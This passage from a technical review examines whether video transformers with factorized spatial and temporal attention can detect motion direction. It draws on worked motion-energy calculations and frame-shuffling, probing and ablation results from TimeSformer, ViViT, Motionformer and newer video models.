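None of these models contains attention layers, so researchers can look for the same signatures in joint and factorized video transformers. Most of the signatures can also arise in other ways, so a convincing case for motion energy would require finding several of them in the same circuit.

- **Quadrature pairs.** As a grating drifts, two units or directions in the network's activity should oscillate a quarter cycle apart, and a later unit should hold a steady response by adding their squares. A steady response alone is weak evidence, because averaging over many positions can produce one too.
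- **Opponency.** Adding motion in the opposite direction should reduce the response, and two equal gratings drifting in opposite directions should cancel. Reichardt detectors do the same, so the distinguishing evidence for motion energy is an earlier stage that responds to one direction without subtracting the other.
- **Tuning to space-time frequency.** Researchers can measure responses to gratings at many combinations of spatial and temporal frequency. An early unit should respond to a limited region of these combinations. A velocity-tuned unit should respond along a slanted ridge, where the ratio of the two frequencies is constant. Test gratings should move less than half a cycle per frame, since larger steps make the direction ambiguous or reverse it.
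- **Reverse phi.** When contrast flips on every frame, the direction that the network signals should reverse. A network that matches patches by colour or brightness has no reason to find a consistent reversed match in a random pattern.
- **Indifference to texture.** Dots, bars and noise with the same velocity should produce similar responses at a late stage. Early energy responses should still vary with contrast and spatial frequency. Accurate feature matching can produce the same late result, so indifference to texture does not identify the method.
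- **A local-to-pattern hierarchy.** Early layers should respond to the separate gratings in a plaid and later layers to the whole. The usual measure is the pattern index, arctanh(r_p) − arctanh(r_c), where r_p and r_c are the correlations of a unit's responses with those of an ideal pattern cell and an ideal component cell. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* (2026) applies this test to an artificial network and finds a hierarchy resembling the one in the brain. The network is recurrent and is not a transformer, but the test requires only a unit's responses to gratings and plaids.

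## Whether separate spatial and temporal attention can detect direction

### The separability argument

A simple argument suggests that a factorized model cannot detect the direction of motion at all. It has three premises:

1. A space-time separable filter responds equally strongly to a pattern that drifts left and to the same pattern drifting right.
2. A factorized model mixes information across space in one step and across time in another.
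3. A network that mixes space and time in separate steps can compute only separable filters.

Separate spatial and temporal steps can produce filters that are not separable, so the argument fails even though its premise about separable filters is correct and its premise about factorized models is true by definition.

The argument that separate spatial and temporal attention cannot detect direction would hold for a much simpler network, in which each token was a single number and the attention weights were fixed. The spatial step would take a weighted sum over positions, with weights f(x), and the temporal step would take a weighted sum over frames, with weights g(t). Together they would apply the separable filter f(x)·g(t). Adding heads would not change this, because several spatial heads would add up to one function of position and several temporal heads to one function of time. Nor would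 adding layers of the same kind, since separable filters applied in sequence make another separable filter.

A token in a Base-size transformer has 768 numbers, however, and the value matrices can send different numbers along different paths. One temporal head can read one number from the previous frame while another head reads a different number from the current frame. If both add their results to the same coordinate of the token, the combined filter is

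f₁(x)·g₁(t) + f₂(x)·g₂(t)

This sum reduces to a single product only if the two spatial functions have the same shape or the two temporal functions do. Otherwise it remains a sum of two separable filters, the minimum that Adelson and Bergen give for direction selectivity.

### Motion energy from two temporal heads

For the grating that moves a quarter cycle between two frames, the leftward energy is (o1 + e2)² + (e1 − o2)², where e and o are the responses of an even and an odd spatial filter and the digit is the frame number. A single TimeSformer block has all the parts needed to compute this.

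The spatial filters can come from the matrix that turns a patch's pixels into a token. Each row is a filter over 16 by 16 pixels, so one row can be an even filter and another an odd one. Every token then contains its own e and o.

A temporal head also has to select a frame. Each token includes a vector that encodes its time in the clip, so the query and key matrices can make each token's query match the key from one frame earlier far better than any other key. The softmax then gives nearly all the weight to the previous frame, whatever the frames show. A second head can select the current frame in the same way.

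The table follows the calculation for a grating that starts at a phase of 30 degrees.

| Term | Part of the network that supplies it | Leftward shift | Rightward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Previous-frame head | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| o1 | Previous-frame head | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| e2 | Current-frame head | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| o2 | Current-frame head | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| o1 + e2 | Both heads, adding to one coordinate | 1.00 | 0 |
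| e1 − o2 | Both heads, adding to another coordinate, with o2 negated | 1.73 | 0 |
| Leftward energy | MLP | 4.00 | 0 |

The spatial step that follows can leave these coordinates of the residual stream unchanged. The MLP then has to square the two sums. ViViT's MLP uses GELU, a smooth nonlinear function that passes large positive inputs and blocks large negative ones. If one hidden unit receives z and another receives −z, their outputs add up to about 0.8z² when z is small, with an error of no more than about 4% for z between −0.5 and 0.5. Computing both leftward and rightward energy takes eight hidden units. *VidTr* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a factorized model of similar size whose MLPs have 3,072 hidden units.

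Transformer layers normalise each token before both attention and the MLP, which mainly rescales it. If normalisation multiplies the responses in the two frames by s₁ and s₂, a rightward shift of δ gives an opponent energy of 4·s₁·s₂·sin δ. Because s₁ and s₂ are positive, the sign still gives the correct direction.

Spatial heads can build the filters for patterns wider than a patch. Softmax weights are always positive, so a single spatial head can only average over positions, but its value matrix can reverse the sign of the result. If one head averages the patches to the left and another subtracts the average of those to the right, together they form an odd filter several patches wide. Subtracting both sides from the centre gives an even filter. The temporal heads in the next layer can combine these responses across frames.

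A recurrent temporal step can also detect direction. In TRecViT, each coordinate of the memory can fade at its own rate, so different coordinates can have different time courses. Suppose the network stores the even response in a memory that keeps 90% of its content at each step, then adds the memory's output to the odd response from the current frame, with the two scaled to contribute equally. For a grating that moves a quarter cycle per frame, the square of this sum is on average about five times as large for one direction as for the other.

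This shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them. Bertasius and colleagues initialize TimeSformer's temporal heads as copies of an image model's spatial heads, so a head that selects the previous frame would have to develop during training on video. A trained network could also detect direction in another way, because attention weights that change with the clip do not form a fixed filter, separable or otherwise.

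### The two-step route between displaced patches

Factorized attention restricts how a model can track an object between locations. Suppose a ball is at location a in frame 1 and at location b in frame 2. A joint attention head can compare the two tokens directly, but a model with divided attention needs two steps.

In TimeSformer, where the temporal step comes first, the information can take this route within one block:

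1. In the temporal step, the token at a in frame 2 reads the token at a in frame 1. The patch now shows only grass, but its token also stores a copy of the ball's features.
2. In the spatial step, the token at b in frame 2 compares its query with the keys of all tokens in that frame. It finds a match at a, because of the stored copy. If the value vector includes the position of a, the token at b receives the information that the ball was there one frame earlier.

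Let x(a,1) and x(a,2) be the tokens at location a in the two frames, q the query from b, K the spatial key matrix, C the matrix that the temporal head applies to what it copies, and α the weight it gives to frame 1. Leaving out normalisation and the scaling by √d, the spatial score is

q · K[x(a,2) + α·C·x(a,1)] = q·K·x(a,2) + α·q·K·C·x(a,1)

The part with x(a,1) is the comparison that a joint head makes directly. The part with x(a,2) comes from the grass and can interfere with that comparison. A model can avoid this by storing the copy in coordinates that nothing else uses and having the key matrix read only those coordinates. The score can then match that of a joint model.

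This uses up temporal heads, though. A joint head in a Base-size model compares 64-number keys and collects 64-number values. To imitate it for a single pair of frames, the temporal step may have to copy all 128 numbers, which takes two heads. Doing this for all seven other frames in TimeSformer's standard clip would take 14 heads, but each layer has only 12. The temporal step also has to copy the ball's features before any comparison can show whether they are useful.

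If the spatial step comes first, as in ViViT, information can cross from a to b within frame 1 and then move forward in time at b. This requires the token at b in frame 1 to attend to the ball among 195 other patches, before the ball has reached b. If the temporal step comes first, the token at a only has to attend to the right frame among seven others. Stacking layers removes most of this difference, because each layer's temporal step comes before the next layer's spatial step. This may be why the order of the steps has so little effect on accuracy.

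Developers of video generators have criticised factorized attention for this indirect route. Many of these generators are diffusion transformers, which turn random noise into a video step by step. In *CogVideoX*, Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person whose head moves a long way between two frames. With separate attention, the head in the later frame cannot attend directly to the head in the earlier one, so the information has to pass through patches of background. They argue that this makes learning harder and fast-moving objects difficult to keep consistent, and they use joint attention instead.

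### How frame sampling turns motion into jumps

The indirect route matters more when objects move far between frames. Video transformers usually skip most of a video's frames, which makes objects move farther between the frames that remain. TimeSformer's standard version uses one frame in 32, so an object that moves 2 pixels per frame in the original video jumps 64 pixels, or four patch widths, between the frames the model receives. The table gives the jump for the same object in other factorized models.

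| Model | Frames in a clip | Frames sampled | Jump in pixels | Jump in patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 8 | 1 in 32 | 64 | 4 |
| VidTr-S | 8 | 1 in 8 | 16 | 1 |
| TimeSformer-L | 96 | 1 in 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| ViViT | 32 | 1 in 2 | 4 | 0.25 |

Motion energy also fails for large jumps, because it gives the correct direction only if a pattern moves less than half a cycle between frames. For a jump of 64 pixels, the pattern's cycle must be longer than 128 pixels, which is more than half the width of TimeSformer's frame. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, the width of a patch, must move less than 8 pixels between sampled frames. This limit is a quarter of a pixel per original frame in the standard TimeSformer and 4 pixels in ViViT.

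Because the standard TimeSformer samples frames sparsely, it can make little use of local motion energy unless motion is very slow or patterns are very coarse. To follow faster motion, it has to match patches at different locations, which requires the two-step route.

Zhang and colleagues found that VidTr-S did poorly on actions with fast, local motion. Its accuracy on clips of people shaking their heads was 21.7 percentage points lower than that of I3D, a convolutional network. Sampling may explain part of this gap, because a head can turn and return between two sampled frames. I3D also differs from VidTr in many ways besides attention, so the gap is weak evidence about factorized attention. Within their own model, Zhang and colleagues found almost the same overall accuracy on Kinetics-400 with separate attention (77.7%) as with joint attention (77.5%).

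### What a factorized encoder can retain

A factorized encoder is more restricted than a divided model, because its temporal transformer receives only one vector per time step. In a Base-size model this vector has 768 numbers. Storing one even and one odd response for each of 196 patches would take 392 numbers, and doing so for four orientations would take 1,568. The vector is therefore too small to hold a map detailed enough for a later layer to compute motion at every location.

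Detecting motion of the whole picture requires much less. If a grating fills the frame, the temporal transformer can compute motion energy from just one even and one odd response for the entire picture. A steady camera pan could produce a similar signal.

Tubelets also let a factorized encoder detect local motion. With two-frame tubelets, a single row of the matrix that creates the tokens can compute o1 + e2. That row is a slanted filter, so the model can be direction-selective before any attention. The MLPs in the spatial transformer can then compute local motion energy, and the frame vector can summarise the result.

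Arnab and colleagues tested how much the temporal transformer contributes in a model with two-frame tubelets. Removing it and averaging the frame vectors lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 75.8% on Kinetics-400 and from 43.7% to 38.8% on Epic Kitchens. The average doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, so the remaining accuracy had to come from appearance and any motion the tubelets had captured. On Kinetics-400, a single temporal layer recovered most of the loss, reaching 78.6%, and twelve layers reached only 78.9%.

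### Trajectory attention

Patrick, Campbell and colleagues (2021) point out in *Keeping Your Eye on the Ball* that when objects or the camera move, the same location in two frames may show unrelated things. They designed the attention in their model, Motionformer, to solve this problem of displaced patches by gathering information from wherever an object has gone.

For a patch at location s in frame t, trajectory attention works in two steps:

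1. The layer compares the patch's query with the keys of all patches in another frame t′ and applies the softmax within that frame alone. It uses the resulting weights to add up the values:

   y(s, t, t′) = Σ softmax(q(s,t)·k(s′,t′)) · v(s′,t′), summed over all locations s′ in frame t′

Doing this for every frame gives T vectors, each drawn mostly from the patches that best match the original one. The layer then computes new queries, keys and values from these vectors and applies attention across them, as in an ordinary temporal step.

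A divided model's temporal step combines T vectors from the same location, while trajectory attention combines T vectors from matching locations. The matches are soft, so if a ball covers four patches, all four can contribute. Patrick and colleagues call a set of matches between pairs of frames a "trajectory", but the matches need not form a smooth path.

They tested the design on Kinetics-400 and on Something-Something V2, which has more than 200,000 clips of 174 actions. Objects and backgrounds in the second dataset are similar across actions, so a model has to rely more on movement. Restricting a model to a single frame lowered accuracy by 39 points on Something-Something V2 but only 7 points on Kinetics-400.

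| Attention | Billions of operations | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 180.6 | 79.2% | 64.0% |
| Divided | 185.8 | 78.5% | 64.2% |
| Trajectory | 369.5 | 79.7% | 66.5% |
| Trajectory, with one softmax over all frames | 369.5 | 77.2% | 60.9% |
| Trajectory, with averaging across time | 180.6 | 76.0% | 60.0% |

Joint attention can compare displaced patches directly, but when Bertasius and colleagues tested both designs on Something-Something V2, joint attention reached 58.5% accuracy and divided attention reached 59.5%. Direct comparison therefore does not seem to be enough to improve recognition of actions that depend on movement.

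How the model uses the comparisons appears to matter more. In joint attention, a patch can put nearly all its weight on its own frame and ignore the rest. Trajectory attention gives every frame a total weight of 1, so the layer has to find the best available match in each. Removing this rule lowered accuracy on Something-Something V2 by 5.6 points. With or without the rule, trajectory attention needs about twice as much computation as the other two designs, so extra computation alone cannot explain the gain.

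The comparisons also have to be fairly exact. Patrick and colleagues developed an approximation that cut memory use from 7.4 to 3.6 gigabytes, but its accuracy on Something-Something V2 was 63.8%, slightly below that of divided attention.

Two-frame tubelets also raised the accuracy of trajectory attention on Something-Something V2, from 65.8% to 66.5% with the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that tubelets lowered VidTr's accuracy on Kinetics-400, but their tubelets also halved the number of tokens, which left the model with less detail.

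Higher accuracy on action labels is only indirect evidence of better motion processing. Trajectory attention lets a model combine several views of the same object, which could make the object easier to recognise even if the model never measures how it moves.

### Designs that add motion information

Attention can find a match, but it doesn't record where the match was unless the value vectors encode location. Zhuang, Bai and colleagues argue in *A Renaissance of Explicit Motion Information Mining from Transformers for Action Recognition* (2025) that this loss of displacement information makes transformers weaker on datasets that depend on movement.

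Their module compares each token with a 7 by 7 window of tokens around the same location in the next frame. This gives 49 similarity scores, one for each displacement within the window. If the score for two patches to the right is highest, the content has probably moved there. Optical flow networks use similar sets of scores, called cost volumes. The module uses the scores as attention weights and also passes them through a small network that turns them into motion features.

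Zhuang and colleagues added the module to Uniformer, which has convolutional layers followed by layers with joint attention. On the first version of Something-Something, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.8%. With the motion features removed from the module, accuracy was 58.1%, so those features account for less than half of the gain. The rest came from changes such as the local window. Replacing every attention layer with the module lowered accuracy to 55.8%, which suggests that the model still needs attention over the whole clip. On Kinetics-400, the module made almost no difference.

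For video generators, *FrameDiT* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2026) proposes *matrix attention*, which keeps the spatial step and changes the temporal one. Learned matrices mix all the tokens of each frame, and each head then computes one similarity score for every pair of frames. This lets information move between any two locations. But the mixing weights are the same for every video and each score applies to whole frames, so the temporal step does not match individual patches across frames.

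Models that Le and colleagues trained from scratch with matrix attention produced more coherent motion than models with ordinary factorized attention. But when they replaced the temporal attention in an already trained generator with matrix attention, the output looked like a series of unrelated images, even after further training. Le and colleagues suggest that the original temporal attention, which links only the same location across frames, had learned strong priors about motion. The new layers also started from random weights, so the failure may partly reflect too little training.

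### Whether depth and data make up for the restriction

Defenders of factorized attention can argue that a deep network with enough training data will learn to compensate for the indirect route. After one temporal and one spatial step, any token can hold information from any other token in the clip, and further layers can correct or refine a match.

Evidence that more layers help in practice is weak. Bertasius and colleagues tried a "Large" TimeSformer, and its accuracy was about 1% lower than that of the Base version on both Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2. They suspect that the datasets were too small for a larger model. The Large version has twice as many layers, but its token vectors are also longer, so the test does not isolate the effect of depth.

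More training video seems to help. When Bertasius and colleagues trained on parts of Something-Something V2, TimeSformer was more accurate than two convolutional networks only if it had at least three quarters of the roughly 170,000 training clips. On Kinetics-400, it was more accurate even with a quarter of the data. This fits the idea that a factorized model needs many examples to learn about movement, but the experiment did not include a joint model, which might need just as many. Training on a larger set of still images left TimeSformer's accuracy on Something-Something V2 at 59.5%, though it raised accuracy on Kinetics-400 from 75.8% to 78.0%.

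Longer or more detailed input also improved accuracy on Something-Something V2. TimeSformer-L, with 96 closely spaced frames, reached 62.4%, and a version with 16 frames at twice the resolution reached 62.2%. Smaller movements between frames may explain the improvement in TimeSformer-L, but accuracy can also improve without them, since doubling the resolution makes a given movement cover more patches.

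Joint attention has nevertheless largely replaced alternating spatial and temporal attention in leading video generators, according to *Fast Video Generation with Sliding Tile Attention* (2025). The paper suggests that this is because alternating attention misses relations between tokens that differ in both location and time. *DFSAttn* (2026) also describes joint attention as the standard in state-of-the-art video diffusion transformers, although it accounts for most of their computation. Generating a video may require more precise tracking of moving parts than labelling an action does. Faster software may also have contributed to the change, as Yang and colleagues chose joint attention partly because such software had made it practical.

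Joint models still partly divide attention between space and time, however. *Sparse VideoGen* (2025) found two types of head in trained generators with joint attention. Temporal heads attend mainly to the same location in different frames, much like the temporal step of a factorized model, while spatial heads attend mainly to nearby patches. The spatial heads also attend to neighbouring frames, so they can directly compare the patches an object occupies before and after it moves a short distance, which no head in a strictly factorized model can do. *Follow-Your-Motion* (2025) uses a similar division to separate motion from appearance in the video generator Wan, but its method assigns every head to one type or the other, so it cannot show how well the heads fit those types.

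## How much trained models rely on frame order and change over time

A model with separate spatial and temporal attention can compute the direction of motion if it has suitable weights. Whether it learns those weights depends partly on its training data, because measuring movement adds little when the scenery is enough to label a clip. The simplest way to find out how much TimeSformer uses other frames is to train it without temporal attention and compare the results.

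### TimeSformer with and without temporal attention

Bertasius and colleagues trained five versions of TimeSformer on Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2. In one of them, attention worked only within each frame.

| Attention | Parameters (millions) | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial only | 85.9 | 76.9% | 36.6% |
| Joint | 85.9 | 77.4% | 58.5% |
| Divided | 121.4 | 78.0% | 59.5% |
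| Nearby patches, then a sparse sample of the clip | 121.4 | 75.9% | 56.3% |
| Separate steps for time, width and height | 156.8 | 73.5% | 56.2% |

Spatial attention alone was 1.1 points less accurate than divided attention on Kinetics-400 and 22.9 points less accurate on Something-Something V2. The number of parameters can't explain the larger gap, since joint space-time attention has as many parameters as spatial attention but was much more accurate on Something-Something V2.

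Kinetics-400 requires little temporal attention because a single frame is often enough to identify the action. *Time Is MattEr* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "riding a bike", where almost any frame shows a person on a bicycle. Something-Something V2, by contrast, has separate classes for moving two objects closer together and moving them apart. A frame from the middle of either action looks much the same, so a model needs the frame order to distinguish them.

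In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021) shuffled the frames of each clip and called an action class temporal if people could no longer recognise the action. They used people rather than a computer model because a model's biases would have affected the choice of classes. Something-Something V2 also has static classes, such as "folding something", which help explain how a network without temporal attention could still choose the right one of 174 labels 36.6% of the time.

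### Change without order

Another experiment by Bertasius and colleagues helps separate the order of frames from the changes between them. They trained a version of their model whose position vectors encoded only a patch's place in the frame, not the frame's place in the clip. Its temporal attention can still compare frames, but it has no information about their order, so the model's output is the same however the frames are arranged.

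This version reached 52.5% on Something-Something V2, about 16 points more than spatial attention alone and 7 points less than the full model. Most of the benefit of temporal attention therefore seems to come from comparing frames as an unordered set. The split is only approximate because the networks were trained separately and one that knows the frame order may also use the changes differently. On Kinetics-400, removing order information lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

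A version with no position vectors reached 45.8% on Something-Something V2, 9 points more than a version with only spatial attention. This model has no direct information about where a patch lies, but its temporal attention still compares each location with the same location in other frames.

### Measuring static and dynamic information

In *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) measured what networks encode internally, whereas accuracy shows what a model needs for one task. They call information static if a single frame can supply it and dynamic if it takes several frames. Dynamic information includes motion as well as changes without motion, such as the flashing of a stationary light.

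Their method has three steps:

1. Make *dynamic pairs* by repainting a clip in two different styles. The two copies differ in colour, brightness and texture, but things move in the same way in both.
2. Make *static pairs* by keeping the style the same and shuffling the frames. The two copies contain the same pictures in a different order.
3. Run both copies through the network and average each channel, meaning one coordinate of a layer's activity, over the whole clip. Then calculate how strongly the channel's values for the first copies correlate with its values for the second copies across the dataset.

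A channel counts as static if its correlation is above 0.5 only for static pairs, dynamic if only for dynamic pairs, joint if for both, and residual if for neither. Kowal and colleagues chose 0.5 because it is halfway between no correlation and a perfect positive one.

They also calculate static and dynamic shares for a whole layer. If S_s and S_d are the average correlations for static and dynamic pairs, then

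dynamic share = exp(S_d) / [exp(S_s) + exp(S_d) + exp(1)]

The last term represents pairs of identical clips, whose correlation is always 1. The formula compresses the results into a narrow range. A layer with perfect correlation on static pairs and none on dynamic pairs would have a dynamic share of 16%, and one with perfect correlation on both would have 33%.

The table gives the shares for the last layer of two convolutional networks, SlowOnly and FastOnly, which are the two branches of the SlowFast network, each trained separately. SlowOnly takes 8 frames, one in every 8 of the video, and FastOnly takes 32 frames, one in every 2.

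| Training data | Dynamic, SlowOnly | Dynamic, FastOnly | Static, SlowOnly | Static, FastOnly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 21.4% | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.9% |
| Diving48 | 23.1% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 27.3% |
| Something-Something V2 | 23.6% | 28.5% | 32.6% | 23.0% |

SlowOnly's shares on Kinetics-400 correspond to average correlations of about 0.37 for dynamic pairs and 0.95 for static pairs. FastOnly's correlations on Something-Something V2 are about 0.47 for dynamic pairs and 0.25 for static pairs, so it encodes more dynamic than static information. The conference version of the study, *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), gives dynamic shares on Something-Something V2 of 28.2% for SlowOnly and 31.6% for FastOnly. FastOnly has the higher share in both versions, but differences of a few points should be interpreted cautiously.

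TimeSformer, trained on Kinetics-400, resembled the single-branch convolutional networks other than FastOnly. It had mainly static and joint channels, and their ratio stayed stable across layers. Its dynamic share rose until about halfway through the network, then levelled off and fell slightly. FastOnly had some specialised dynamic channels, and the fast branch of the full SlowFast network had more. Connections from the fast branch raised the slow branch's dynamic share by 3.3 points.

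To test whether SlowFast uses its dynamic channels, Kowal and colleagues set channels in its last layer to zero. Zeroing the 70% of channels most associated with dynamic information reduced accuracy on Something-Something V2 by 5% more than zeroing the 70% most associated with static information.

### Shape, sampling and a misleading dataset

Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that object shape confounds their measure. Repainting a clip leaves the outlines of objects mostly intact, so a channel that encodes shape can correlate strongly on dynamic pairs even if it never compares frames. They argue that static and dynamic information cannot be fully separated, because an object's motion also reveals its boundary.

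The opposite error is also possible. A channel that responds to how much a clip flickers, regardless of frame order, would correlate strongly on static pairs and be classified as static or joint.

The comparison with TimeSformer also confounds architecture with frame sampling, because TimeSformer received one frame in 32 while FastOnly received one in 2. Since temporal processing hardly improves performance on Kinetics-400, the result may not hold for a TimeSformer trained on Something-Something V2.

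The same study changed the interpretation of Diving48, a dataset of 48 kinds of dive that differ by as little as one rotation or flip. Its creators designed it so that models could not rely on static cues. Yet when trained on Diving48 instead of Kinetics-400, SlowOnly networks encoded about as much static and dynamic information, and FastOnly networks encoded somewhat less of both.

Kowal and colleagues trained and tested networks on shuffled clips. Accuracy fell little on Diving48 and Kinetics-400 but much more on Something-Something V2. Many dives may be recognisable from the diver's body positions in any order. TimeSformer-L's higher accuracy on Diving48 (81.0%, compared with 77.6% for a SlowFast network) is therefore weak evidence that it processes motion better.

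### Shuffling frames at test time

A network trained on shuffled clips can learn to adapt to them, but shuffling only the test clips shows how much an already trained network depends on frame order. Yun and colleagues ran this test on publicly released versions of TimeSformer and Motionformer, the trajectory-attention model, using Something-Something V2.

| Model | Frames | Normal order | Shuffled | Loss in points |
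|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 8 | 59.1% | 46.4% | 12.7 |
| TimeSformer, high resolution | 16 | 61.8% | 49.7% | 12.1 |
| TimeSformer-L | 64 | 62.0% | 55.1% | 6.9 |
| Motionformer | 16 | 66.5% | 43.9% | 22.6 |
| Motionformer-L | 32 | 68.1% | 40.7% | 27.4 |

TimeSformer-L depended least on frame order, although its frames are the closest together of any TimeSformer version. This counts against the idea that its higher accuracy comes from measuring small movements between frames. A longer clip may help mainly by providing more views of the action.

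Motionformer lost much more, which fits its design for following objects between locations. But part of the loss could occur because shuffling puts unrelated frames into the same two-frame tubelet, an input the model did not encounter in training.

Dependence on frame order also varies with training. Yun and colleagues trained their own 8-frame TimeSformer, which fell from 62.1% to 41.3% when they shuffled the frames. This 20.8-point drop is much larger than that of the released 8-frame version.

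When TimeSformer was trained on a smaller set of 16 static classes, its accuracy was 84.1% whether the frames were in order or shuffled. With six temporal classes, shuffling reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 57.0%. Random guessing among six classes would give 17%, so the shuffled frames still contained useful clues. For example, a single frame can show whether someone has lifted a whole object or only one end of it. On a tenth of Kinetics-400, shuffling made almost no difference to TimeSformer or Motionformer.

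Yun and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify each frame's place in the clip from its averaged tokens. For Motionformer, accuracy was 99.5% at the third block and 45.6% at the last. High accuracy in early blocks is unsurprising because the position vectors at the input already identify each frame's place. Yun and colleagues interpret the decline as a loss of temporal information, but a later block could discard the frame number after using it to determine what happened.

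### Making a model sensitive to order

A large drop after shuffling does not show that a model measures motion. Yun and colleagues added three tasks to TimeSformer's training, separately and together. In the first, the model predicted each frame's place in the clip. In the second, it was trained to assign equal probability to every class whenever the frames were shuffled. In the third, it predicted the direction of optical flow at each patch, choosing from eight directions and no movement.

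| Added task | Normal order | Shuffled | Six temporal classes, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 41.3% | 84.9% |
| Frame position | 62.6% | 39.7% | 88.0% |
| Uncertainty on shuffled clips | 62.7% | 10.9% | 88.1% |
| Flow direction | 62.6% | 39.5% | 87.3% |
| All three | 63.7% | 25.3% | 90.2% |

The second task made TimeSformer extremely sensitive to shuffling, but raised its accuracy on ordinary clips by only 0.6 points. The model could solve this task by recognising the abrupt jumps in a shuffled clip, without measuring which way anything moved. Training on flow direction, the only one of the three tasks directly about motion, improved accuracy by about as much as the other two.

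### Shuffled and single-frame tests on newer models

These experiments on TimeSformer date from 2021 and 2022, when most video transformers learned from action labels, often after training on still images. Many newer encoders learn from large collections of unlabelled video and use joint attention. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) tested five such encoders and the video generator LTX-Video, using probes that classify events as physically possible or impossible.

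They used two benchmarks, IntPhys2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). Each IntPhys2 scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and the probe must rate both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this one time in six. MVP pairs similar-looking videos that have opposite answers, and the probe must get both right, which random guessing would do for a quarter of the pairs.

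Punzo and colleagues used three types of probe, and the table shows results for the most powerful, which has its own attention layers. They trained it on normal clips, then tested it on clips with the frames shuffled or with one frame repeated throughout.

| Model | IntPhys2, normal | Shuffled | One frame | MVP, normal | Shuffled | One frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 66.7% | 39.2% | 15.7% | 95.0% | 72.1% | 10.6% |
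| V-JEPA 2 | 78.4% | 54.9% | 17.6% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 21.5% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 15.7% | 94.9% | 81.2% | 15.5% |
| VideoMAE | 76.5% | 52.9% | 17.6% | 92.0% | 69.8% | 16.5% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 62.7% | 47.1% | 19.6% | 91.1% | 56.7% | 14.7% |
| LTX-Video | 43.1% | 17.6% | 7.8% | 84.2% | 35.0% | 9.8% |

When each video was replaced by a single repeated frame, every encoder fell to roughly chance on IntPhys2. Scores on MVP fell below 25%, probably because the two videos in a pair look so alike that the probe often gives both the same answer. Static appearance therefore explains little of the original performance.

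Shuffling had less uniform effects. V-JEPA 2.1 kept exactly the same score on IntPhys2, which suggests that its probe used changes between frames without needing their order. For example, if a ball changes colour while hidden, the frames show two colours in any order. However, the IntPhys2 test set has only 51 scenes, each worth about 2 percentage points, and gains on some scenes could have cancelled losses on others. Shuffling lowered V-JEPA 2.1's score by 13.7 points on MVP, which has 989 test pairs.

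All five encoders use two-frame tubelets, so shuffling gives them unnatural combinations of frames, as it does with Motionformer. Some of the dependence on order may also come from the probe's attention layers rather than the encoder.

Other recent tests suggest that the order of longer segments matters more than the order of individual frames. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared V-JEPA 2.1, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE V2 and VideoPrism on 1,738 clips from Something-Something V2. Rearranging whole segments, which preserves most of the motion within each segment, reduced accuracy by more than half as much as full shuffling did. VideoPrism, the only factorized model of the four, showed the same pattern. But it identified only 20.6% of the original clips correctly, compared with 63.6% for V-JEPA 2.1, so its result is harder to interpret.

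Models also rely more on frame order when the input contains less static information. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) trained VideoMAE V2 and UniFormerV2 to identify basketball players from their free throws. Training and testing on shuffled frames reduced performance moderately with ordinary video and much more with silhouettes, which hide faces, jerseys and texture.

Newer systems do not always use frame order, even when it would help. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) shuffled the frames in clips of facial expressions. The score of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images and video, rose slightly from 0.551 to 0.554. Video networks specialised for recognising emotion lost a lot of accuracy when the frames were shuffled, so the order contained useful information that Qwen3-VL made little use of.

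### Order, change and motion

Frame-shuffling and single-frame tests measure two different kinds of sensitivity, and neither is enough to establish a third ability:

- **Sensitivity to change** means that a model responds differently to a clip than to one of its frames repeated.
- **Sensitivity to order** means that its response changes when the same frames appear in a different sequence.
- **Computing motion** means that its response depends on the direction or speed in which a pattern moves.

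A very simple model can have the first two without the third. Suppose it measures the average brightness of each of four frames, b1 to b4, and computes

output = (b3 + b4) − (b1 + b2)

| Clip | Brightness of the four frames | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp gets brighter | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| The same clip reversed | 4, 3, 2, 1 | −4 |
| The same clip shuffled | 2, 4, 1, 3 | −2 |
| One frame repeated | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
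| Stripes drift right | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Stripes drift left | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

The model passes both the shuffled-frame and single-frame tests, even though nothing in the lamp clip moves. Because it measures brightness, it also gives the same output for stripes drifting in opposite directions, as long as whole stripes fill the frame and the average brightness stays constant. If it measured an object's size instead, it could distinguish "moving something towards the camera" from "moving something away from the camera", two temporal classes in Something-Something V2, without any direction-selective filter.

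A model can also compute motion while being fairly insensitive to order. If it detects motion within each two-frame tubelet and averages the results over the clip, rearranging whole tubelets does not change the average. But shuffling individual frames would disrupt the motion detection, so what a shuffling test can detect depends on the size of the pieces it rearranges.

Trained systems can also get information about order from outside the video encoder. Kim and colleagues trained language models on clips with rearranged segments, using tokens from either V-JEPA 2.1 or SigLIP, an image encoder that processes each frame separately. Performance on questions about order improved by 1.9 points with V-JEPA 2.1 and 1.7 points with SigLIP. They explain that rearranging events mainly changes where tokens appear in the sequence, which the language model can detect without an encoder that compares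 frames.

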